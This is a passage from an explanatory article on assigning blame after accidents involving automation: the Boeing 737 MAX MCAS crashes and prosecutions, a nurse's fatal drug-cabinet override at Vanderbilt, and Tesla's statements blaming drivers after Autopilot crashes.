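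Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that the third pilot had diagnosed the fault and told the crew how to stop it. According to KNKT, he gave the warning and helped later in the flight, but the captain recognised the runaway stabiliser. In both accounts, the crew had one more person watching than on an ordinary flight.

The same crew then made decisions that hurt the next crew. They flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active, which KNKT considered highly unusual, and the captain did not report the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the faults he had been told about and returned the aircraft to service. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would probably have led engineers to the bad sensor. Boeing had certified this alert as standard, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.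 According to Business Jet Traveler, it did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

The next morning, the crew of flight 610 faced the same false readings without a third pilot or a full report. At the first MCAS activation, the captain responded to the heavy column by pulling it back within two seconds, but this did not stop the software. He did not use the trim switch, which would have stopped it, until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds.

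For more than five minutes, the captain kept countering MCAS with the trim switch and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He began reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first called for its opening steps, which pilots are supposed to memorize. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight-control problem, but they never declared an emergency.

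The captain then handed over control without explaining how much he had been trimming. In the last minute, MCAS lowered the nose for a total of about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow, but couldn't stop the dive.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. In November 2018, the FAA had issued an emergency directive on what a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could do. The agency told pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there, though the directive did not name MCAS.

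Just after flight 302 took off, its left sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After the flaps came up, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected this. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the directive instructed. But the stabiliser was still tilted too far nose-down. The crew had to keep pulling on the column and could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel.

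About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the trim motor back on. This broke the FAA's instruction, but it was an understandable attempt to raise the nose after the manual trim wheel had failed. They used the trim switch only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they did not regain control.

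### The dispute over foreign pilots

After Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report in November 2018, Boeing stressed that the crew of the previous flight had used the runaway stabiliser procedure, and noted that the report did not state whether the crew of flight 610 had done so. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, accepted that Boeing was responsible for removing the risk posed by MCAS, but later that month he said that "in some cases" pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Boeing (2019) was more cautious in its statement on the final report, commending the Indonesian committee for its efforts to establish the facts.

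Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said at a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, made this argument most fully in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (*New York Times Magazine*, September 2019). He called the crashes "a textbook failure of airmanship". In his view, competent pilots would have treated the fault as an ordinary trim problem, slowed down and switched off the trim motor. He blamed fast-growing airlines, weak regulators and training that taught pilots to follow routines but not to fly well. He also criticised Boeing for relying on a level of skill that many airline pilots no longer had.

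Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, replied in a letter to the magazine. He agreed that poor training and inexperience were problems worldwide, but said they did not excuse the design of MCAS, which he called a "death trap". In June 2019 he had told the House committee that he had flown recreations of the accidents in a simulator and that, even knowing what was coming, he could see how the crews had run out of time and altitude.

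The flight on 28 October is Langewiesche's best evidence because it shows that the fault was survivable. The crew had never heard of MCAS, but they noticed that the stabiliser was moving, used an existing procedure and landed safely. However, they also flew for Lion Air, so the flight is poor evidence for blaming foreign pilots. They took 220 seconds to solve a problem for which the guidelines allowed about four, and an aircraft is unsafe if it depends on pilots reacting that much faster than even a successful crew did.

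The first officer's training record is also evidence against the crew. His instructors had noted problems with handling the aircraft, recovering from stalls and choosing the right checklist, and some of these reappeared on the last flight. The record supports criticism of him and of Lion Air, which had responded to such weaknesses with extra briefings that did not work. It is weak evidence about Indonesian pilots in general and no evidence about the captain, who was Indian and had passed all his checks.

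Graves's claim is hard to test because no American airline crew is known to have had the same failure on a MAX. In what is called the substitution test, investigators ask whether a comparably qualified person would probably have done the same. The only evidence here is a handful of flights and simulator sessions, but it includes a Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond and Sullenberger's experience in the simulator. Both suggest that the emergency would have been difficult for American pilots too, though not that they would have crashed.

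### The Indonesian and Ethiopian reports

KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash:

- Boeing and the FAA made assumptions about how crews would respond that turned out to be wrong.
- Because of these assumptions and an incomplete review of the alerts, they considered a single sensor acceptable.
- The single sensor left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
- Manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS.
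- The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work.
- The repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor and did not notice.
- Engineers did not detect the error when they installed it.
- The previous crew's log entry omitted the stick shaker and the runaway stabiliser procedure.
- The accident crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls, partly because of weaknesses in flying by hand, using checklists and communicating.

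Of the nine contributing factors KNKT listed, five concern the aircraft's design and certification, two concern the sensor's repair and installation, and two concern the pilots of the crashed flight and the flight before it. Karmini and Mason, in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, quoted an investigator as saying that if one of the nine had not occurred, "maybe the accident wouldn't have happened". KNKT did not rank the factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, nevertheless described Boeing as the catalyst. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentioned the design and the pilots in its headline but not maintenance, although the article reported that the FAA had revoked the repair shop's certificate.

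Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, was much less critical of the crew. It listed repeated, uncommanded MCAS activations as the most probable cause. The contributing factors concerned Boeing's design, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and the information and training the company provided. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the investigators worked for a bureau within Ethiopia's civil aviation authority. The state also owned the airline, so the investigators had an interest in the result.

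The NTSB and the BEA, which had both taken part in the investigation, objected publicly within weeks. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but wanted the Ethiopians to add that the crew had not used the electric trim enough or controlled the engines' thrust. It thought the crew could have recovered by using the existing procedures correctly. It also wanted the airline's failure to prepare its crews listed as a contributing factor. The BEA said the report had neglected the crew's performance. It noted that the pilots had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated, and that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot. The pilots had left the engines near take-off power, and the growing speed put so much load on the tail that the manual trim wheel became too hard to turn.

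These objections had merit even though the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. Other airlines needed to know that high thrust could make the manual wheel useless. But the criticisms of the crew do not weaken the case against Boeing. If pilots can survive a software fault only by trimming fully, limiting their speed and ignoring several false alarms, some crews will fail, and the manufacturer should plan for that. The Indonesian report is more useful than the Ethiopian one because KNKT examined the crew's mistakes in detail and still directed most of its criticism at the design.

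The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the two crashes to Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

### The criminal cases against Forkner and Boeing

US prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft. He had dealt with the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. In November 2016 he learned in a simulator that MCAS operated at low speeds. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators", adding that he had done so unknowingly. Prosecutors alleged that he then hid the low-speed operation from the FAA so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. His lawyers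 argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting him of all four remaining wire fraud charges.

The verdict means only that prosecutors failed to prove Forkner's guilt. Boeing had already admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the government suspends a charge while a company meets certain conditions, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including about $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States, concerned what Boeing told a regulator, not whether it had caused the deaths. The Justice Department said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. That narrow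 account is hard to reconcile with the engineering and certification failures that KNKT and the House committee described.

In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, objecting to its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department instead reached a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the case. Under the agreement, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including further money for the families.

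The judge dismissed the case against Boeing on 6 November 2025. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest, but concluded that he had no authority to refuse it. Relatives of the victims, who had wanted a trial, asked the federal appeals court in New Orleans to overturn his decision.

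## The nurse convicted after overriding a drug-dispensing cabinet

In March 2022, a Nashville jury convicted a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, of criminally negligent homicide. On 26 December 2017, she had injected Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, with a drug that paralyses the muscles instead of the sedative Murphey's doctor had ordered. Vaught had taken the wrong drug from a computerised cabinet by using a function called an override. She said that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, but prosecutors called her use of one reckless and did not charge the hospital.

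### How a dispensing cabinet works

Most US hospitals use automated dispensing cabinets, which are sets of locked drawers controlled by a computer. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit group that collects reports of drug errors, explains how they work in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*. Normally a doctor enters an order, a pharmacist checks it, and the drug appears on the patient's list, called the profile. The nurse selects the drug from the profile, and the cabinet unlocks it.

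Waiting for the pharmacist's check could harm a patient in an emergency, so the override lets a nurse take a drug before the check and choose from a much longer list. To save time, the cabinet shows matching drugs after the nurse types a few letters. On Vanderbilt's model, one letter was enough. Hospitals can decide which drugs nurses may take by override and, on some models, require a second nurse to confirm the choice.

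Selecting the wrong drug from these lists was a known hazard long before Murphey's death. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory described a hospital whose staff had confused diazepam, a sedative, with diltiazem, a heart drug. The hospital concluded that the cabinet seemed to "confirm" the mistake, because the nurse assumed the drug it released was the one she had meant to select.

### From the order to the injection

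Murphey had entered intensive care two days earlier with bleeding in the brain, and was well enough for her doctor to order a move to a less intensive unit. While waiting for a scan, she asked for something to ease her claustrophobia, and the doctor ordered Versed, a brand name for midazolam. A radiology technician said that the nurse in radiology was uncomfortable giving it and that Murphey would need monitoring, so the intensive care unit sent Vaught. Vaught was helping wherever the unit needed her that day, was training a new nurse, and had been on her way to another task in the emergency department.

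The pharmacist approved the order at 2:49 p.m., according to the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Vaught typed "VE" under Murphey's profile and found nothing, because the cabinet was searching by generic name and listed the drug as midazolam. She turned on the override, typed "VE" again and, at 2:59, chose the first drug that appeared, vecuronium. Patient Safety Solutions notes that she recalled talking to the trainee about their next task as she typed.

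Vaught noticed that the drug was a powder and turned the vial over to look for mixing instructions, but did not read the name on the front. She injected Murphey and left for the emergency department. A technician checked on Murphey by camera and assumed from her closed eyes that she was resting. The picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A porter found her unresponsive, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29. The team restarted her heart, but her brain had been without oxygen for too long. She died early the next morning after doctors withdrew life support.

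### The prosecution's case

Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored repeated warnings. Court documents mention at least five warnings or pop-ups about the paralysing drug, according to Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022). The table lists the main checks beside the weaknesses that ISMP and CMS found at the same points.

| Stage | What Vaught missed or did not do | Weakness in the hospital's system |
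|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for the generic name, midazolam | The doctor could order by brand name, but the cabinet searched by generic name |
| Override | Heed a red box restricting overrides to urgent orders | Two letters gave access to a paralysing drug, with no second nurse to confirm |
| Vial | Read the name and the cap's "Warning: Paralyzing Agent", or realise that Versed is never a powder | Other nurses had already overlooked or misunderstood the same cap |
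| Injection | Compare the vial with the order | Radiology had no bar-code scanner |
| Afterwards | Stay and watch Murphey's breathing | The policy on giving drugs did not say how or how often to monitor patients |

Prosecutor Brittani Flatt told jurors that the drug's pocket in the cabinet also carried a warning, and that Vaught had walked with the vial for five minutes without looking at it (NewsChannel 5's *Trial of RaDonda Vaught, former Vanderbilt Medical Center nurse*). State investigators reported that Vaught had given Versed to patients before, so she had reason to know it came as a liquid (WKRN's *Board revokes license of Vanderbilt nurse accused of administering patient fatal dose*).

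The lack of monitoring is the strongest part of this case, because it would have been dangerous even with the correct drug, Versed, which can slow or stop a patient's breathing. A nurse who had stayed would probably have seen within minutes that Murphey was in trouble, while there was still time to ventilate her.

Vaught had told her colleagues about the mistake as soon as she learned of it and answered investigators' questions in detail. Flatt used those answers against her, quoting her as saying, "I shouldn't have overridden, because it wasn't an emergency" (Loller, 2022, *Homicide trial for ex-nurse's medication error goes to jury*).

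### The defence's case

Vaught's lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that Vanderbilt had made her a scapegoat to protect its reputation. He called one witness, a nurse educator who had worked with her, while the prosecution called 16. Some of the most useful testimony for Vaught came from the prosecution's side. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse, testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*.

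Vaught did not testify at the trial, but she had told the state nursing board in 2021 that the delays came from a new electronic records system and that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides. She said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) puts the number at almost two dozen, by various nurses. Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets weeks before Murphey's death, according to Sportskeeda's *What did RaDonda Vaught do?*

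The lack of a scanner also supports the defence. Bar-code scanning checks a drug against the patient's order just before a nurse gives it, and would very probably have exposed the mistake. Prosecutors replied that without a scanner, nurses had to rely on their own checks. ISMP faults the defence for calling no expert on medication safety or human error, which left jurors with little explanation of how the hospital's systems had contributed.

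Strianse also questioned whether the injection had killed Murphey. Vaught had mixed the drug to a strength of 1 mg per millilitre, and staff later found two syringes, both labelled as saline, holding 8 ml and 1.5 ml. If she drew up the full 10 ml, she injected about 2 mg or about 8.5 mg, depending on which syringe had held the drug. The county medical examiner, Feng Li, had said that a small dose would not be very harmful, and a Vanderbilt neurologist thought the brain injury could have caused the death. But the injection is by far the more likely explanation, because Murphey had been awake and alert, and her heart stopped within half an hour of Vaught's visit to the cabinet.

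### How Vanderbilt and the regulators responded

Vanderbilt fired Vaught and reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the death publicly. Vanderbilt told the family about the error but did not report it to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. The medical examiner's office was told that the death was natural. A Vanderbilt doctor apparently dismissed talk of a medication error as "hearsay", according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn't tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*.

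An anonymous tip brought federal inspectors to the hospital in late October 2018. CMS found that patients were in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious finding. Vanderbilt had classed vecuronium as a high-risk drug but gave staff no guidance on monitoring patients who received it, and had not thoroughly analysed the causes of the death. CMS also found that nurses had failed to follow the hospital's policies, so its report doesn't fully support either side. The agency threatened to end Vanderbilt's Medicare contract but accepted a plan of correction on 29 November, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CMS accepts Vanderbilt's plan to correct Medicare deficiencies*.

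The hospital had already removed vecuronium from the override list in March 2018 but left a similar drug, rocuronium, on it for emergencies. Lorie Brown, a past president of the nurse attorneys' association, told reporters that nobody should ever be able to get vecuronium by override. Vanderbilt's decision to keep rocuronium on the list suggests that its staff needed quick access to one paralysing drug, but not both. After the inspection, the hospital also made nurses type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug, so a search for Versed could no longer produce one.

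Ramona Smith, an agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, testified that the state health department had concluded that Vanderbilt bore "a heavy burden of responsibility". A department lawyer had said the department could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence. Smith's investigation dealt only with Vaught's error. The lack of charges therefore did not mean anyone had cleared the hospital, just as the Arizona prosecutor's letter left open whether Uber had been careless.

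The health department at first closed Vaught's case without taking action. It reversed that decision after prosecutors charged her in 2019, and in July 2021 the nursing board revoked her licence and fined her $3,000.

### The verdict

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, which requires a person to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide covers someone who should have noticed such a risk and whose failure to do so was a gross departure from ordinary care. On 25 March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide and convicted her of the lesser offence and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. On 13 May the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She could have received eight years in prison, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *The Blame Game*.

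ISMP called the verdict a travesty of justice. It argued mainly that Vaught was not reckless, because she never saw the danger. A prosecution expert had compared her to a drunk driver, and ISMP replied that drunk drivers know they are taking a risk. This is a good answer to the original charge, which the jury also rejected, but it does much less to show that an ordinary nurse would have overlooked the same things.

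ISMP also accuses prosecutors of outcome bias, arguing that they would not have charged Vaught if Murphey had survived. That is probably true, though any homicide charge depends on a death. ISMP warns that nurses will now hide mistakes, which is plausible because prosecutors used Vaught's openness against her, but it gives no figures on whether reporting has fallen.

Vaught now farms sheep and gives talks about the case to hospital staff and other professional groups. HealthDay's *Nurse Convicted In Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into Cautionary Tale* (2026) reports that she gave more than 20 talks in 2025, for $5,000 to $10,000 each. She says she knows this could look like profiting from the tragedy. After she told her story on Nashville public radio in March 2026, a retired nurse wrote to the station that such mistakes could never be justified.

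### Whether the override was a violation

An on-screen warning restricted overrides to urgent orders. Vaught admitted that her order was not urgent, so under the written rules she should not have used an override.

Nurses seem to have used overrides routinely. They used twenty in three days for Murphey alone, about seven a day, and it is unlikely that all of them were emergencies. She arrived on 24 December, after Vanderbilt says it had fixed the cabinets, so either the repair had not solved the problem or the nurses had kept the habit. The hospital can't fairly treat one more breach as exceptional if it let staff break the rule this often.

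The override didn't save any time, because the pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes earlier. But Vaught could not easily have known that, since a drug missing from the profile because of a search setting looked much like one the pharmacist had not yet approved. She had learned to use the override to deal with delays.

Routine overrides do not explain why Vaught failed to read the label. Once a nurse bypasses the approved list, reading the name on the vial is one of the last safeguards, especially in a department without a scanner. Vaught noticed the powder and assumed that the hospital had bought a substitute during a drug shortage, which was a reason to read the name.

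Before and after Murphey's death, ISMP received reports of other staff who made the same selection error, typing "VE" for Versed and taking out vecuronium. The substitution test therefore favours Vaught on the override and the wrong selection, but less so on the checks that followed. Janie Harvey Garner, who founded a large nurses' group, told Michigan Public that she had also once switched two powerful drugs but caught the mistake in a last-minute check.

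### Changes to cabinets and the law

In January 2019 ISMP urged cabinet manufacturers to make nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name. Typing "VERSE" cannot bring up vecuronium. But longer searches take more time and depend on correct spelling.

Omnicell, one of the two largest manufacturers, added a five-letter search in 2020, but hospitals had to turn it on. Its rival BD planned to make the feature standard on its Pyxis cabinets in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A 5-letter fix for medication errors*. A later article, *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, reported that hospitals still had to opt in to the feature on both companies' cabinets. KFF Health News counted at least eight cases since 2017 in which staff searched with only a few letters and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. The true number is probably much higher, because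 hospitals do not have to report most mix-ups.

Some legislators responded to the verdict by limiting prosecutions. In 2024 Kentucky passed House Bill 159, which protects health workers from criminal liability for harm they cause while providing care. It makes exceptions for gross negligence and for wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. A similar law in Tennessee might not have protected Vaught, since the jury found her guilty of gross neglect.

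The question of charging a hospital came up again in Nashville in August 2026, after a pharmacy error at Ascension Saint Thomas Midtown harmed four patients and left at least one paralysed. While the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation was still examining the case, a malpractice lawyer told Beres that he expected civil claims but no prosecution (*Could a Nashville hospital face criminal charges over catastrophic drug mix-up?*).

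## Tesla's public statements about drivers after Autopilot crashes

After several crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla published details from the car's records about what the driver had done. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Engineers class it as Level 2, which means the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla can often read a crashed car's records before anyone outside the company, and can publish its version of events long before investigators report.

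After Walter Huang died in an Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla blamed him for not paying attention. The National Transportation Safety Board later agreed that he was distracted, but also included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a death in another Autopilot crash.

### What Tesla published about Walter Huang

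On the morning of 23 March 2018, Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X on Highway 101 with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane where an exit branches off to the left. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. An earlier crash had wrecked the barrier's attenuator, a device that softens impacts.

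Tesla issued its first statement four days later, before it had recovered the car's records. The company blamed the damaged attenuator for the severity of the crash. It also said that Tesla owners had driven that stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015, according to Teslarati's *Tesla issues statement on fatal Model X crash as NTSB opens investigation*. That count is weak evidence of how well Autopilot steered there, because it includes any trips on which the driver corrected a mistake in time.

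On 30 March Tesla confirmed in a post, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation*, that Autopilot had been on. Tesla wrote that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel "earlier in the drive", and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash. It also said he had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds, but "no action was taken".

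These details could all be accurate and still mislead. The NTSB's preliminary report, published that June, said that the warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash and that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. The car sensed hands by the turning force on the wheel, so it could miss a light grip. Tesla's post did not explain why the car had left its lane.

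On 10 April Tesla went further, saying the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so", according to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). The car gave Huang no collision alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. But Tesla had dropped the words "earlier in the drive" from its account of the warnings, so readers could easily think the car had warned him about the barrier.

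Tesla also cited Huang's family, who had said he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that spot. This counts against Huang, because he had a particular reason to be careful there. But it also suggests that Autopilot had steered badly there before.

In 2016, Tesla used its records to counter a driver's account after a Model X hit a guardrail in Montana. The driver said that Autopilot had left the road by itself. Tesla replied that he had not responded to an alert to hold the wheel, according to Electrek's *Tesla says that driver didn’t use Autopilot properly in Model X accident* (2016). Both statements could be true, but only Tesla had a data log to support its version.

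### The NTSB removes Tesla from the investigation

Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation of Huang's death. Parties provide technical experts and agree not to release information about the crash themselves. After Tesla's March posts, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt explained these rules to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in a call on 6 April. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Four days later, Tesla issued its statement blaming Huang, and Sumwalt removed the company from the investigation on 11 April.

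In his letter confirming the decision to remove Tesla as a party to the investigation, published by the NTSB (2018), Sumwalt called Tesla's statement incomplete and said it speculated about the cause. KTVU reported in *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party* that the board said such releases often lead to wrong assumptions about the probable cause. Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn because it could not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for over a year. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* that Tesla had acted to pre-empt its removal.

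Tesla's complaint about the delay was reasonable, because the NTSB did not announce its findings until February 2020 and thousands of people were using Autopilot in the meantime. Tesla also disclosed that Autopilot had been on, which hurt its own case. But it wrote mainly about Huang's behaviour, when the most useful warning for those drivers would have been that Autopilot could steer towards a barrier where lanes divide. Outsiders also could not check Tesla's selection of facts. Boeing later stressed what the Lion Air crews had done, but it was commenting on a published report.

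In the board's finding of probable cause, Autopilot steered the car towards the barrier because of its limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also said Huang's injuries were worse because the highway patrol had not reported the damaged attenuator and the state was slow to repair such equipment.

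Tesla was right about the attenuator and probably right that Huang was not paying attention, but it was wrong to treat his inattention as a full explanation, because he would not have hit the barrier if the car had stayed in its lane. The board was inconsistent about citing software as a cause. Three months earlier, it had left Uber's software out of its statement of causes for the Tempe crash.

At the hearing, Sumwalt said drivers could not play video games while using Autopilot, "yet that's precisely what we found that this driver was doing", according to ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020). In its formal wording, the board said only that a game was the likely distraction.

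The NTSB also warned that drivers would keep misusing Autopilot unless Tesla monitored them better. Consumer Reports noted that in an earlier crash it investigated, the driver had not touched the wheel for the last three minutes and 41 seconds. Tesla told investigators that it was up to the driver to decide where Autopilot was suitable, according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, shortly before a trial.

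### Tesla's safety statistics

In its post of 30 March, Tesla also argued that its cars were unusually safe. It reported one death for every 320 million miles in Teslas with Autopilot hardware, 3.7 times the distance per death across all US vehicles (86 million miles).

This comparison does not isolate the effect of Autopilot. Tesla counted every mile driven in cars that had the hardware, including miles with Autopilot off. It also compared its fairly new and expensive cars with a national fleet that includes many old ones, and did not match the types of road.

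Tesla then claimed that its level of safety would save about 900,000 lives a year worldwide. Dividing 1.25 million annual road deaths by 3.7 and subtracting the result from the total gives this figure. The calculation assumes that the American ratio would hold in countries with very different roads and traffic. According to Fortune, Tesla also said the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%, but some safety experts called this a misleading description of the government's data.

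Even sound statistics could not have settled who was responsible for Huang's death. A system can prevent many crashes and still cause one.

### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes these events and which facts the parties disputed.

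The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

McGee called 911 and said, "I wasn't looking". He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at 62 mph. He also knew that Autopilot did not stop for signs and that stopping was his job, but he testified that he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

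The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert about them or brake. Tesla says its emergency braking worked only for hazards in the car's own lane, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore conceded that he had never concluded that the emergency braking should have activated.

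Tesla's records also contained evidence against Tesla. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car suspended Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already received one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

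### The owner's manual and other warnings

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that a driver must switch on automatic steering from the touchscreen while parked and accept its limitations. Each time the driver uses it, the driver gets a message to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. According to the manual, the feature is only for highways and limited-access roads, with "a fully attentive driver". McGee admitted that he understood his duty to control the car.

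Tesla argued that people crashed while looking at phones long before Autopilot existed, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. Tesla warned that if juries punish manufacturers whenever reckless drivers misuse a safety feature, companies will offer fewer of them and careful drivers will lose the protection they provide.

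The evidence about McGee's own conduct is strong, and he had more control over the last few seconds than Tesla did. The manual is a weaker defence, because Tesla said that Autopilot's steering was only for certain roads but let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including the road where McGee crashed. A software restriction would have worked even for drivers who ignored the manual.

McGee said he had never read the manual. Tesla argued that under Florida law, a warning the driver never read cannot have caused a crash, even if the warning was inadequate. By this argument, the manual protects Tesla whether or not the driver reads it, since anyone who has read it knows the risk and no one else can complain about the wording. The argument may be legally sound, but it gives manufacturers little reason to find out whether their warnings work.

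Tesla's account of the warnings on the night of the crash resembles its statements about Huang. It told the court that McGee received an audible alert to hold the wheel and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. According to the court's order, a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake came about 66 seconds before impact, and McGee received no further alert until Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision. If both accounts are correct, nearly all the warnings came at least a minute before the crash, and none concerned the junction or the parked car.

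### The dispute over the crash data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of concealing data from McGee's car. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) mentioned reports that Tesla had deleted some of the data from the moments before the crash and then denied ever having it.

Tesla denied any cover-up. It said that Judge Beth Bloom had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data survived. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue to the jury that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

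Tesla complained that jurors would not distinguish between these two uses. Cummings gave that complaint some support when she told reporters that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. She was not on the jury, so her statement is weak evidence of what the jurors thought. But the dispute shows how much plaintiffs can depend on a manufacturer for evidence against it.

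### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, were bystanders, so Tesla could not argue that they had caused the crash.

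Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had settled separately with McGee. Their main arguments against Tesla were that Autopilot should not have been usable on that road and did too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla had to pay only its share of these sums, but the jury also awarded punitive damages against it.

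| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
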